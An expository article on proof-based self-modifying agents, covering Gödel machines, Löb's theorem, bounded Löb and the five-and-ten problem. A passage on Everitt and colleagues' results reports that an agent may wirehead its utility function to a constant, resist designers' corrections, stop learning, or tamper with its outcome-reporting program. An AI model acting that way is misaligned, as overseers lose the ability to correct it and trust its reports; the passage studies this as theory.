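Fallenstein and Soares relate the design to the researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback, which could be to do nothing, makes the AI almost certainly not destructive. Whether it is probably beneficial depends on the suggester, which the designers choose because they expect it to find something better than the fallback.

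### Two definitions of one function

A small example shows how much depends on the definition of EU. There is a single observation, 0, and there are three actions, 0, 1 and 2. The fallback is action 0, and T is ZFC. Let Con(ZFC) abbreviate ¬□_ZFC⌜0 = 1⌝, the sentence stating that ZFC is consistent. The definition of EU is:

- EU(0, 0) = 0.5;
- EU(0, 1) = 0.7;
- EU(0, 2) = 1 if Con(ZFC), and 0 otherwise.

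This is a proper definition. ZFC proves that either Con(ZFC) or its negation holds, so it proves that EU(0, 2) has exactly one value, though it cannot prove which.

The target theorem for action 1 comes down to 0.7 ≥ 0.5, which ZFC proves easily. For action 2, the target theorem is EU(0̄, 2̄) ≥ 0.5. If Con(ZFC) holds, the left side is 1 and the inequality is true. If Con(ZFC) fails, the left side is 0 and the inequality is false. ZFC can go through these two cases, so it proves

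EU(0̄, 2̄) ≥ 0.5 ↔ Con(ZFC).

A proof of the target theorem would therefore give a proof of Con(ZFC). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC has no such proof if it is consistent, so no suggester can get this agent to take action 2. If ZFC is sound, it can't prove that action 2 is worse than the fallback either, but the agent treats an action without a proof just as it treats a bad one, so it can get at most 0.7.

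If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the target theorem for action 2. The verifier would then accept action 2 as soon as the suggester found a proof of that theorem. The action would be worth 0 in this case, which is the only case where the agent can take it.

Let EU⁺ have the same values for actions 0 and 1, but with EU⁺(0, 2) = 1 outright. The target theorem for action 2 becomes 1 ≥ 0.5. A suggester that looks for the best action it can justify will then propose action 2 with a short proof, and the agent will take it and get 1.

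If ZFC is consistent, EU and EU⁺ give the same number for every action. Set theory defines a function as the set of its inputs paired with their outputs, so EU and EU⁺ are the same function. The two agents still behave differently, because an agent's behaviour depends on the formula that defines its utility function as well as on the function itself. The definition mattered in the same way for the number c in the previous section, which was defined by whether the program M stops.

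The agent can justify the same actions under two differently worded definitions if T proves that they give the same value for every observation and action. Any proof of a target theorem under one definition then becomes a proof under the other with a few added lines. A suggester with limited time may still treat the definitions differently if the proof that they agree is too long for it to find.

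Moving to a stronger theory solves this case but not the general problem. ZFC with Con(ZFC) as an extra axiom proves the target theorem for action 2 under either definition. But the designers could then make the value of action 2 depend on the consistency of the stronger theory, and the difference would return. Payoffs that depend on the consistency of ZFC are artificial, but the same difference can arise whenever an action's value depends on whether some program ever stops, and a self-modifying agent has to reason about programs.

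### The Gödel machine

The suggester-verifier architecture is a simplified relative of the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber describes as a computer whose program p has two parts running side by side. One part deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, a proof searcher, looks for a new program, called switchprog, and a proof that running it would be worthwhile. Switchprog may rewrite all of p, including the proof searcher.

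The machine's axioms describe the hardware, the initial contents of its memory, the rewards and costs of events, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also describe the machine's program p, which is not circular because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. The last group defines the utility function u, which is typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present to the end of the machine's life.

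The machine builds its proofs with six instructions, which can, for example, add an axiom, apply a rule to earlier lines, or delete a line. None of them can write down an arbitrary formula, so every proof is valid and the machine needs no separate verifier. One instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds what it finds as a theorem, such as "at time 7775555, bits 6 to 9 were 1001". Observations enter the proofs through this instruction, whereas in Fallenstein and Soares's model they enter as the numeral ō.

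The target theorem is about a single bit of memory, the switchbit. It compares two versions of the machine's state at a time t₁ in the near future:

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0).

If the bit is 1, switchprog takes over, and if it is 0, p keeps running. The theorem is about a future time, t₁, because checking the proof takes time. When the machine has a proof and enough time remains, it sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog. Schmidhuber also allows a version with ≥ instead of >, under which the machine changes itself once it has proved that switching is at least as good as not switching.

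The right-hand side makes this comparison more demanding than one with a fixed fallback action. If p carries on, it keeps searching and may find a better switchprog later, and the utility of carrying on accounts for that possibility. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now is better than waiting for the searcher to find another one. His theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the conclusion holds only if what they prove about the comparison is true.

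Fallenstein and Soares note that their agent becomes essentially a Gödel machine if its fallback policy is to keep choosing actions by the suggester-verifier method. Comparing a proposed action with this fallback then involves the agent's own future proofs, which makes the target theorems much harder to prove.

The two designs also represent the agent's beliefs differently. A Gödel machine has axioms about the physical world, and if one of them is false, the machine may prove a false target theorem. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the beliefs are part of the definition of EU, which adds no assumptions to ZFC. If those beliefs are wrong, the target theorem is still true of EU, but EU is no longer a good guide to what will happen. The agent can make the same bad choice in both designs, but only a mistaken axiom can make T inconsistent.

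Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that for some environments and utility functions it will never prove any target theorem. He replies that humans cannot do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. The example of EU and EU⁺ counts against this, because a person who believes that ZFC is consistent has a good reason to choose action 2 but no proof in ZFC. More recent self-editing programs rely on tests instead. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and favour the versions that score higher on programming benchmarks, although they find that a high score is not the same as high potential for further improvement.

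### Goals that are simply met or not

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents have a goal G instead of a utility function. G is a sentence that is true if the agent succeeds and false if it fails, and the agent takes an action only after proving "if I take this action, then G". Fallenstein (2013) explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that "I take this action" becomes a formal sentence stating that a certain program stops and outputs the action. That program is the agent itself, so the agent's source code has to refer to itself.

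A goal can include a utility threshold, such as "utility is at least 7". Fallenstein calls an agent with such a goal a satisficer. A maximiser looks for the action with the highest utility, and a meliorizer tries to improve on a fallback. The maximiser has the hardest task of the three because it must prove that no other action is better, which a realistic agent will rarely manage.

A satisficer's designers have to pick the threshold in advance. With the payoffs under EU, the agent can justify action 1 if the threshold is 0.6, but can't justify any action if it is 0.8. A meliorizer gets its standard from the fallback, so it adapts to situations where every option is good or every option is poor, but it has to consider an action it may not take. Fallenstein and Soares evaluate actions with the function EU, which has a value for every action, because deriving the values from sentences of the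 form "if I take this action, utility is n" can give badly wrong results for actions the agent does not take.

What an agent can prove about a yes-or-no goal G depends on how G is defined, just as it does for EU. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot prove that action 2 achieves G if G is "I take action 2 and ZFC is consistent", but the proof is immediate if G is just "I take action 2".

### Changing the utility function

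An agent that can rewrite its code can also rewrite the definition of its utility function, and it must use some definition to judge whether the change is an improvement. If it uses the new definition, it will approve a change to one that gives every outcome the highest score.

Schmidhuber answers that the machine may change its utility function, and even the form of its target theorem, but only after proving that the change is better according to its current utility function. It therefore won't switch to what he calls a "bogus" function that assigns large rewards for nothing. Fallenstein and Soares's agent works the same way, because a new definition of utility is part of the internal state that an action produces, and the target theorem evaluates that action with the current EU.

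In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove theorems about this choice. Their agent acts in an endless series of steps. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the agent's utility function for the next step. In a parallel version, the second part instead selects the agent's next policy by name. There are always more policies than actions, so some policies have no name.

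They illustrate the danger with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three ways:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
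- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts its future actions as if its current policy would stay in place.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts that its future actions will come from whatever policy it has by then.

For the hedonistic agent, switching its utility function to the constant 1 is optimal. Each step discounts future utility by a factor γ, so the highest possible value is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. The switch achieves this value whatever happens on the board. The ignorant agent predicts that modifying itself changes nothing, so it is indifferent to modifications, including ones that would damage it.

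The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone or changes it harmlessly. It predicts that it would play worse chess if its utility function were the constant 1, and its current function assigns lower utility to worse chess. The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent with an optimal initial policy selects a next policy that would act worse, by the original utility function, after some possible observation. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so this selection has lower expected utility than keeping the initial policy and therefore was not optimal. Repeating the argument at each step shows that every policy the agent adopts acts as well as the initial one in the situations that actually arise.

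Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that some optimal policy never modifies itself. His result holds even for ignorant agents, but it leaves open that other optimal policies do modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues show the stronger result that, for realistic agents, every optimal policy is safe in this sense. The designers also don't have to penalise self-modification in the utility function, so the agent can still make useful changes such as speeding up its code.

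Under this result, the agent keeps its original utility function whether or not it is a good one. If the designers made a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learns, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. The theorem covers only changes to the utility function and the policy, so it doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the program that reports the game's outcome.

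Everitt and colleagues treat utility functions as functions and assume the agent chooses optimally. A proof-based agent has only a definition of its utility function and a fallback, and the rule that the old definition decides has odder results for it. Suppose the payoffs of the three actions come tomorrow, and today the agent only chooses the program that will act then. The fallback is a program that takes action 0.

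An agent that uses EU considers replacing its definition with EU⁺, which would lead it to take action 2 tomorrow. ZFC can prove this by a trace of the new program. But under the old definition the change is worth EU(0, 2), and ZFC cannot prove that this is at least 0.5. So the agent rejects the change, although the new definition describes the same function and would have raised its utility from at most 0.7 to 1.

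An agent that starts with EU⁺ can make the opposite change and adopt EU. The new program would take one of the three actions, and each is worth at least 0.5 under EU⁺. ZFC therefore proves that adopting EU is no worse than the fallback, and the verifier accepts the change. Tomorrow the agent will get at most 0.7, when it could have had 1 by keeping EU⁺. A Gödel machine's target theorem would not allow this change as easily, because it compares the change with keeping the old definition rather than with a fixed fallback.

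## Self-referring definitions and Löb's theorem

A sentence can refer to itself by describing a computation whose result is the sentence's own code, since it cannot contain its own quotation, which would be longer than the sentence. Logicians use this method to build the self-referring sentences behind Tarski's and Gödel's theorems, and programmers can use it to write a program that reconstructs its own text. In 1955 Martin Löb used a self-referring sentence to show that a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it proves φ.

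### The diagonal lemma

Let T be PA, ZFC or any other theory with enough arithmetic to compute with codes. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ F(⌜L⌝).

For instance, if F(x) means "the sentence with code x has no proof in T", then L amounts to "this sentence has no proof in T".

The proof needs only the function sub, which puts the numeral of a number n in place of a coded formula's free variable. If codes are numbers, as in Gödel's scheme, then n can be the code of the formula itself. The proof has five steps:

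1. Let B(x) be the formula F(sub(x, x)).
2. Let b be the code of B(x).
3. Let L be the sentence B(b̄), which is F(sub(b̄, b̄)).
4. By the definition of sub, sub(b, b) is the code of the sentence we get by replacing x with b̄ in B(x). That sentence is B(b̄), which is L.
5. Step 4 is a finite computation, so T can carry it out and prove sub(b̄, b̄) = ⌜L⌝. Replacing sub(b̄, b̄) with ⌜L⌝ turns L into F(⌜L⌝), so T proves L ↔ F(⌜L⌝).

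L does not contain the numeral of its own code. It contains the numeral of B(x)'s code, and a description of how to compute L's code from it. The philosopher W. V. Quine used the same device in English, in sentences like this one:

"is a sentence when it follows its own quotation" is a sentence when it follows its own quotation.

The quoted words correspond to b̄ and the unquoted words to B. Putting the quoted words after their own quotation gives the whole sentence again.

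### Programs that contain their own description

An agent that reasons about its own code needs a description of that code. If the code had to include a complete copy of itself, the copy would have to include another copy, and so on without end. A quine, which is a program that prints its own text, shows how to avoid this. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
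print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked %r. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, so the program needs to store only the template. In the template, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single % sign. The template corresponds to B(x), and filling it with its own quotation corresponds to computing sub(b, b).

A program can do other things with its reconstructed text besides printing it. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 makes this general. Let f be any computable function that turns programs into programs. Then there is a program e such that e and f(e) behave in the same way on every input. The proof again applies something to itself:

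1. For each program x, let d(x) be the following program: on input y, run x on x's own code, and if the result is a program, run that program on y. We can write d(x) down without knowing whether x ever stops.
2. The function that takes x to f(d(x)) is computable, so some program v computes it.
3. Let e be d(v). On input y, e first runs v on v's own code, which gives f(d(v)), or f(e). It then runs f(e) on y, so e behaves just like f(e).

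Suppose designers want an agent that searches for a proof about its own output. They define f(x) as the program "search for a proof that x outputs 1, and output 1 if you find one". The recursion theorem gives them a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), so e searches for a proof that e itself outputs 1. The designers can therefore write "this program" in the agent's code as if the finished text were already available, though the agent still has to work out what that text does when run.

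### Three conditions on provability

With one theory T in view, we can shorten □_T⌜φ⌝ to □φ. Löb's theorem depends on three properties of □, the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because T can check an actual proof of φ. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ and the line ψ, is a proof of ψ, and T can describe this way of joining proofs. D3 is D1 carried out inside T, which has to prove in general that whenever a proof exists, its existence is provable. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that proving D3 takes about a dozen pages. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first version of these conditions in 1939, and Löb simplified them. Some logics of belief avoid Löb's theorem by dropping one of these conditions.

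D1 is a rule about theorems, and T does not in general prove φ → □φ. For example, PA does not prove "if every Goodstein sequence ends, then PA proves that every Goodstein sequence ends". This sentence is false, because every Goodstein sequence does end but PA does not prove it, and PA proves no false sentences.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. Its proof resembles Curry's paradox, which can be used to "prove" that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that S is true. Then what it states holds, so if S is true, Santa Claus exists. We have supposed that S is true, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

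T cannot express this argument because, by Tarski's theorem, it has no predicate meaning "true". Löb replaced truth with provability. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula F(x), "if the sentence with code x is provable, then φ", gives a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → φ. If T proves line 8, then it proves all of the following lines.

| | Line | Reason | Reading when φ is "Santa Claus exists" |
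|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | diagonal lemma | L amounts to "if L is provable, Santa exists" |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | from 1 | If L holds and is provable, Santa exists |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | from 2 by D1 | Line 2 is provable |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | from 3 by D2 | If L is provable, so is "if L is provable, Santa exists" |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | from 4 by D2 | If L is provable, and provably so, then "Santa exists" is provable |
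| 6 | □L → □□L | D3 | If L is provable, it is provably so |
| 7 | □L → □φ | from 5 and 6 | If L is provable, "Santa exists" is provable |
| 8 | □φ → φ | assumption | If "Santa exists" is provable, Santa exists |
| 9 | □L → φ | from 7 and 8 | If L is provable, Santa exists |
| 10 | L | from 1 and 9 | Line 9 is equivalent to L, so L holds |
| 11 | □L | from 10 by D1 | We have just proved L, so L is provable |
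| 12 | φ | from 9 and 11 | Santa exists |

With "provable" in place of "true", the first seven lines show only that if L is provable, then so is φ. The step from "φ is provable" to φ requires line 8, an instance of the soundness schema. A truth predicate would allow this step for every sentence, which is why Curry's argument leads to a contradiction. Löb's argument instead gives a theorem about the sentences for which line 8 is available.

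The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves "if anything, then φ". A consistent theory therefore proves the instance of its soundness schema for φ exactly when it proves φ. PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, so it does not prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds". We can see from outside PA that this implication is true, because PA is sound, but an agent that reasons in PA cannot use it. This affects what the agent can conclude about its own choices and which successors it can approve.

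T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, as the single statement

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Call this statement S. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show that T proves □S → S. Reasoning in T, suppose □S and □(□φ → φ). By D3, the second assumption gives □□(□φ → φ). Combining this with □S by D2 gives □□φ, and combining that with □(□φ → φ) by D2 gives □φ. So T proves □S → S, and hence S. This statement is the main axiom of GL, a logic of provability named after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL captures every general law of provability that theories like PA can prove about themselves.

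### Consistency and Henkin's sentence

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence Con(T), which states that T is consistent, is ¬□(0 = 1). If T proves Con(T), it also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because an implication holds whenever its "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1, so any such T that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

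Gödel's own argument used a sentence G equivalent to ¬□G. Reasoning in T, suppose □G. Then D3 gives □□G, while the definition of G and D2 give □¬□G, so T proves a contradiction. T therefore proves that if T is consistent, then ¬□G, and hence G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G. By D1 it would then prove □G, which contradicts G, so T would be inconsistent.

A proof of Con(T) in T would give little reassurance, because T would also prove Con(T) if it were inconsistent. The more serious problem, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains, is that theories weaker than T cannot prove Con(T) either. For example, PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, because ZFC would then prove its own consistency. A designer who wants to prove that an agent's theory is consistent therefore needs assumptions that go beyond that theory.

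Gödel's G amounts to "I am not provable". The opposite sentence, H, amounts to "I am provable", and T proves H ↔ □H. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether H is provable, and Löb found his theorem in answering this question. T proves □H → H, which is one half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem T proves H, and H is true. This is not obvious from the equivalence alone, because it seems that H could be either provable and true or unprovable and false without contradiction, much as "this sentence is true" could be called true or false.

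### Theories defined through their own provability

We can specify a theory by a program that lists its axioms. By the recursion theorem, the program can use its own code, so the axioms it lists can mention the theory they belong to. One such theory, U, consists of PA and the axiom □_U⌜φ⌝ → φ for every sentence φ. These axioms are U's own soundness schema, which seems to be just what an agent needs, but they make U inconsistent, because by Löb's theorem U then proves every φ. Adding □_PA⌜φ⌝ → φ to PA for every φ does give a sound theory, but the added axioms express the soundness of PA, not of the new theory.

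A circular definition might fit several theories or none. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a theorem on this that Will Sawin proved, with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, at a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It covers any family of theories T₁, T₂, … in which each theory consists of PA and further axioms that a program can generate. These axioms may refer to provability in any theory of the family, including their own and later ones. A solution is a family of theories that PA can prove to fit the definition. The diagonal lemma shows that a solution exists. The theorem states that if U and V are both solutions, PA proves that Uᵢ and Vᵢ have the same theorems for every i.

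If each theory mentioned only earlier ones, we could prove this by going through them in order. A circular definition has no place to start, so the proof uses Löb's theorem instead. It is enough for PA to prove "if PA proves that the families agree, then they agree", as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that the families agree.
2. Each Uᵢ contains PA, so Uᵢ also proves that they agree.
3. Within Uᵢ, "provable in Uⱼ" and "provable in Vⱼ" are therefore interchangeable for every j.
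4. The axioms of Vᵢ differ from those of Uᵢ only in having "provable in Vⱼ" where those of Uᵢ have "provable in Uⱼ". So Uᵢ proves every axiom of Vᵢ, and with them every theorem of Vᵢ.
5. The same argument with U and V exchanged shows that Vᵢ proves every theorem of Uᵢ, so the families agree.

Two designers who write the same circular definition therefore get the same theorems, even if they use different programs to build the theories. The earlier example of EU and EU⁺ was different because ZFC could not prove that the two definitions agreed.

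The theorem also lets us quickly find what a circular definition defines, since any solution we can guess is the only one. For example, the inconsistent theory is a solution to the definition "PA plus the axiom that this theory is consistent", because PA proves that the inconsistent theory is inconsistent, and adding the axiom that it is consistent gives a contradiction. The definition therefore yields only the inconsistent theory, which restates the second incompleteness theorem. Stiennon similarly rules out a family of theories in which each assumes the soundness schema of the next, with no further restriction.

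By contrast, "PA plus the axiom that this theory is inconsistent" defines a consistent theory. The solution is PA plus "M stops", where M is a program that searches for a contradiction in PA. If M stops, PA is inconsistent, and so is this theory. Conversely, if this theory is inconsistent, PA proves that M never stops, and so proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so M stops. PA can carry out both arguments, so it proves that "M stops" and "this theory is inconsistent" are equivalent. The theory is therefore consistent but proves that it isn't, which refutes an instance of its own soundness schema.

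### A theory that states its own truth and its own program

Instead of defining provability by coding, a theory can have an undefined sign for it. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, studies theories whose language is that of arithmetic plus such a sign. Write Kφ for "this theory proves φ". The theory can then state facts about itself without identifying the program that lists its theorems. Suppose we number all programs and let Wₑ be the set of numbers that program e lists. Two schemas that we might want in a theory T are:

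- truth: Kφ → φ, for every sentence φ;
- index: Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ Wₑ, for every sentence φ and one particular number e.

The second schema identifies T's own program by its number, or index. Alexander proved that if a theory has both schemas and some mild further axioms, such as those of arithmetic, then at least one of its axioms is false when K has its intended meaning.

The proof follows a short argument in Alexander (2011), *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, which simplifies earlier work by William Reinhardt. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence φ equivalent to ⌜φ⌝ ∉ Wₑ. In T, suppose φ is false. Then ⌜φ⌝ is in Wₑ, so Kφ holds by the index schema, and φ holds by the truth schema. So T proves φ, and Kφ is true under its intended meaning. If all of T's axioms were true, ⌜φ⌝ would be in Wₑ by the index schema. But φ would also be true, as a theorem of T, so ⌜φ⌝ would not be in Wₑ.

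A theory can have either schema without the other. Timothy Carlson proved that a true theory can state its own truth and also state that it has some index, without stating which. In *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013), the theory instead states its exact index but not its own truth. For each number e, let f(e) be a program that lists the theorems of the theory with e in its index schema. Kleene's theorem gives an e for which e and f(e) produce the same list, so the theory with that e in its index schema states its own index correctly.

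An agent that can inspect its own source code is closer to the second case. It can find out which program it is, so the index schema is more useful to it, but if it adopts that schema, it cannot also adopt the truth schema.

With several theories, the two kinds of statement can coexist. Alexander (2020) constructs families of true theories in which every theory states the index of every other, and each also states the truth of those below it in some order. His construction works when the order has no infinite descent. He proves that this condition is necessary for theories that also contain basic facts about ordinals. He assigns each theory the smallest ordinal above all those that the theory can prove to be ordinals. A theory that states the truth and index of a lower one can list all the ordinals that the lower theory proves to be ordinals, and can prove that some ordinal is at least as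 large as all of them, so its own assigned ordinal is larger. An infinite chain of theories, each stating the truth of the next, would therefore give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which cannot exist. Without the facts about ordinals, some orders with infinite descent allow true theories, though Alexander's proof of this does not construct one.

### Proofs of limited length

A real agent can search only for proofs up to some length. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof in T of at most k characters. In principle, this limit avoids the restriction in Löb's theorem, because for any particular k and φ, T can prove □ₖφ → φ by checking every string of up to k characters. But an alphabet of 20 characters gives 20¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, so nobody could write out this proof even for k = 100. An agent needs a shorter argument, such as one that covers every k at once.

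Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that Löb's theorem then returns. Let p(k) be a formula about the number k. If T proves, for all k in a single proof, that

□ₖp(k̄) → p(k),

then there is a threshold above which T proves p(k) for every k. In the general form, the limit can be a function f(k) instead of k, provided that f grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k.

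Critch's proof follows the twelve lines above and keeps track of proof lengths. A version of the diagonal lemma that allows an extra variable gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to □ₘψ(k̄) → p(k). Here m is a limit smaller than k that grows more slowly than k but faster than log k. If ψ(k̄) has a proof of at most m characters, then for large k there is a proof of p(k̄) with at most k characters, and p(k) follows by the assumption. This corresponds to line 9 and shows that ψ(k) holds for all large k. The argument so far is one proof in T of fixed length. Inserting the numeral of k, which takes about log k characters in binary, turns it into a proof about a particular k. For large k, this proof fits within m characters, so □ₘψ(k̄) holds, and therefore p(k) holds.

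When p(k) is the contradiction 0 = 1 for every k, the theorem's assumption is that no proof of any length k ends in a contradiction, which means that T is consistent. An agent that wants one argument covering every proof length therefore cannot escape the second incompleteness theorem by limiting itself to short proofs.

The theorem can also help limited agents. Critch's example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players are programs that can read each other's source code. FairBotₖ cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two copies meet, each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first, so both should fail. Critch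 asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first.

Let p(k) mean that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so T can prove □ₖp(k̄) → p(k) from the code. By the bounded theorem, both copies cooperate once k is large enough. Critch proves the same result for differently written programs that follow a similar rule.

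Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When k, the limit on proof length, is large, two copies of CUPOD find such proofs and both defect. In each case, the statement that comes true is the one the program was written to try to prove.

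The theorem leaves open how large k has to be in practice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem, along with verifying Critch's conditions for a specific proof system. Critch had argued only informally that T can verify a proof in a length proportional to that of the proof itself. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, verified the conditions for a version of PA with two added symbols for the players' actions. They proved that the length of the verification grows at most like the 16th power of the proof's length. This is enough because the argument needs to verify only proofs that are very short compared with k. The proof assistant Lean has checked the whole argument, and about 96,000 of its 159,000 lines deal with this one condition. The theorem guarantees a threshold for k in this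 system, but nobody has calculated it.

Limited agents also have trouble proving that a search has failed. Even when no proof of φ with at most k characters exists, the consequences of that fact may not be provable within k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding one would make the program cooperate, so the theory would have proved a falsehood, which a sound theory cannot do. The search therefore fails and the program defects. Its defection follows from the failed search but has no proof within k characters, because the search would have found such a proof.

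Consistency is connected to how much longer the proof of a failure must be. For each fixed n, T can prove that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of this proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n, but Duclaux and colleagues do not know whether about n characters would be enough. The outcomes of some games depend on such proof lengths. One of their programs searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates with FairBotₖ, because its search fails. FairBotₖ cooperates in return only if it can prove within k characters that the other program's search fails, and it is unknown whether it can do so for large k.

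## Proofs about the agent's own present choice

FairBot and CUPOD respond to proofs in a fixed way that their programmers chose. An agent with a utility function could instead search, for each action a, for a proof of "if I take a, my utility is u", and then take the action with the highest u. Because of Löb's theorem, such an agent can prove that the better of two actions is worthless. The agent then chooses badly even though its theory is sound and every proof it uses is valid.

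Fallenstein and Soares's agent avoids sentences of this form by using the function EU, which its designers supply. But an agent inside its world may have to work out for itself what depends on its choice, especially if the world contains copies of it or programs that predict it. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 for such cases. A UDT agent works out the expected utility of each policy it could follow, given that its algorithm follows that policy, and picks the best. As Benson-Tilsen (2014) recounts in *UDT with Known Search Order*, Vladimir Slepnev then formalized the theory in logic, using an agent that searches for proofs about its own output.

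### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write this problem as two short programs. The world program outputs the utility U, which is 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. The agent program outputs A, which is 5 or 10, as follows:

1. Search, up to some limit, for proofs of sentences of the form (A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y), where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
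2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The two programs can refer to each other by the method that lets a quine reconstruct its own text. Since the $10 bill is worth more, we would expect the search to find nothing and the agent to take the $10. But let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

The agent's theory T can reason about P in this way:

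1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds a proof with x greater than y, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world program then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so A = 10 is false. An "if … then" sentence with a false "if" part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore P is true.

T thus proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

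Everything T has proved here is true. The agent takes the $5, so "if A = 10, then U = 0" is true, and so is "if A = 10, then U = 10", which T also proves. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious because it makes the $10 look bad only by relying on the fact that the agent won't take it. Thinking longer does not correct the mistake, and the agent gets no evidence against it because it never takes the $10.

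Step 2 assumes that the search runs long enough to find a proof of P. If the limit is very low, the agent finds nothing and takes the $10, so here a more thorough search gives a worse result. For an agent with a limit of k characters, the argument needs a bounded form of Löb's theorem, like the one Critch proved, and holds once k is large enough.

### Search order and proof length

Finding a proof can only lead the agent above to take the $5, which Demski and Garrabrant admit is a slight cheat. A fairer agent would look for each action's utility separately and take the action with the higher utility. Its choice would then depend on the order of its search.

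Benson-Tilsen analyses such agents on the assumption that they have an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether T proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first u for which T proves "if I take this action, U = u". Suppose it tries 0 first for the $10 bill and 5 first for the $5 bill. T can then reason as follows:

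1. Suppose T proves A ≠ 10.
2. Then T proves "if A = 10, then U = 0", because the "if" part is refutable. The agent tries 0 first, so it records 0 for the $10.
3. T also proves "if A = 5, then U = 5", so the agent records 5 for the $5.
4. The agent takes the $5, so A ≠ 10.

T therefore proves □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10, and by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10. If only the search order changes, so that the agent tries the value 10 first for the $10 bill, it records 10 and takes that bill.

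The second step requires T to prove that the agent follows this order. Otherwise, T could not derive "the agent records this value" from "a proof of this sentence exists". Benson-Tilsen points out that the step can't always be available, since the agent could then prove A = 10 in the same way and T would be inconsistent.

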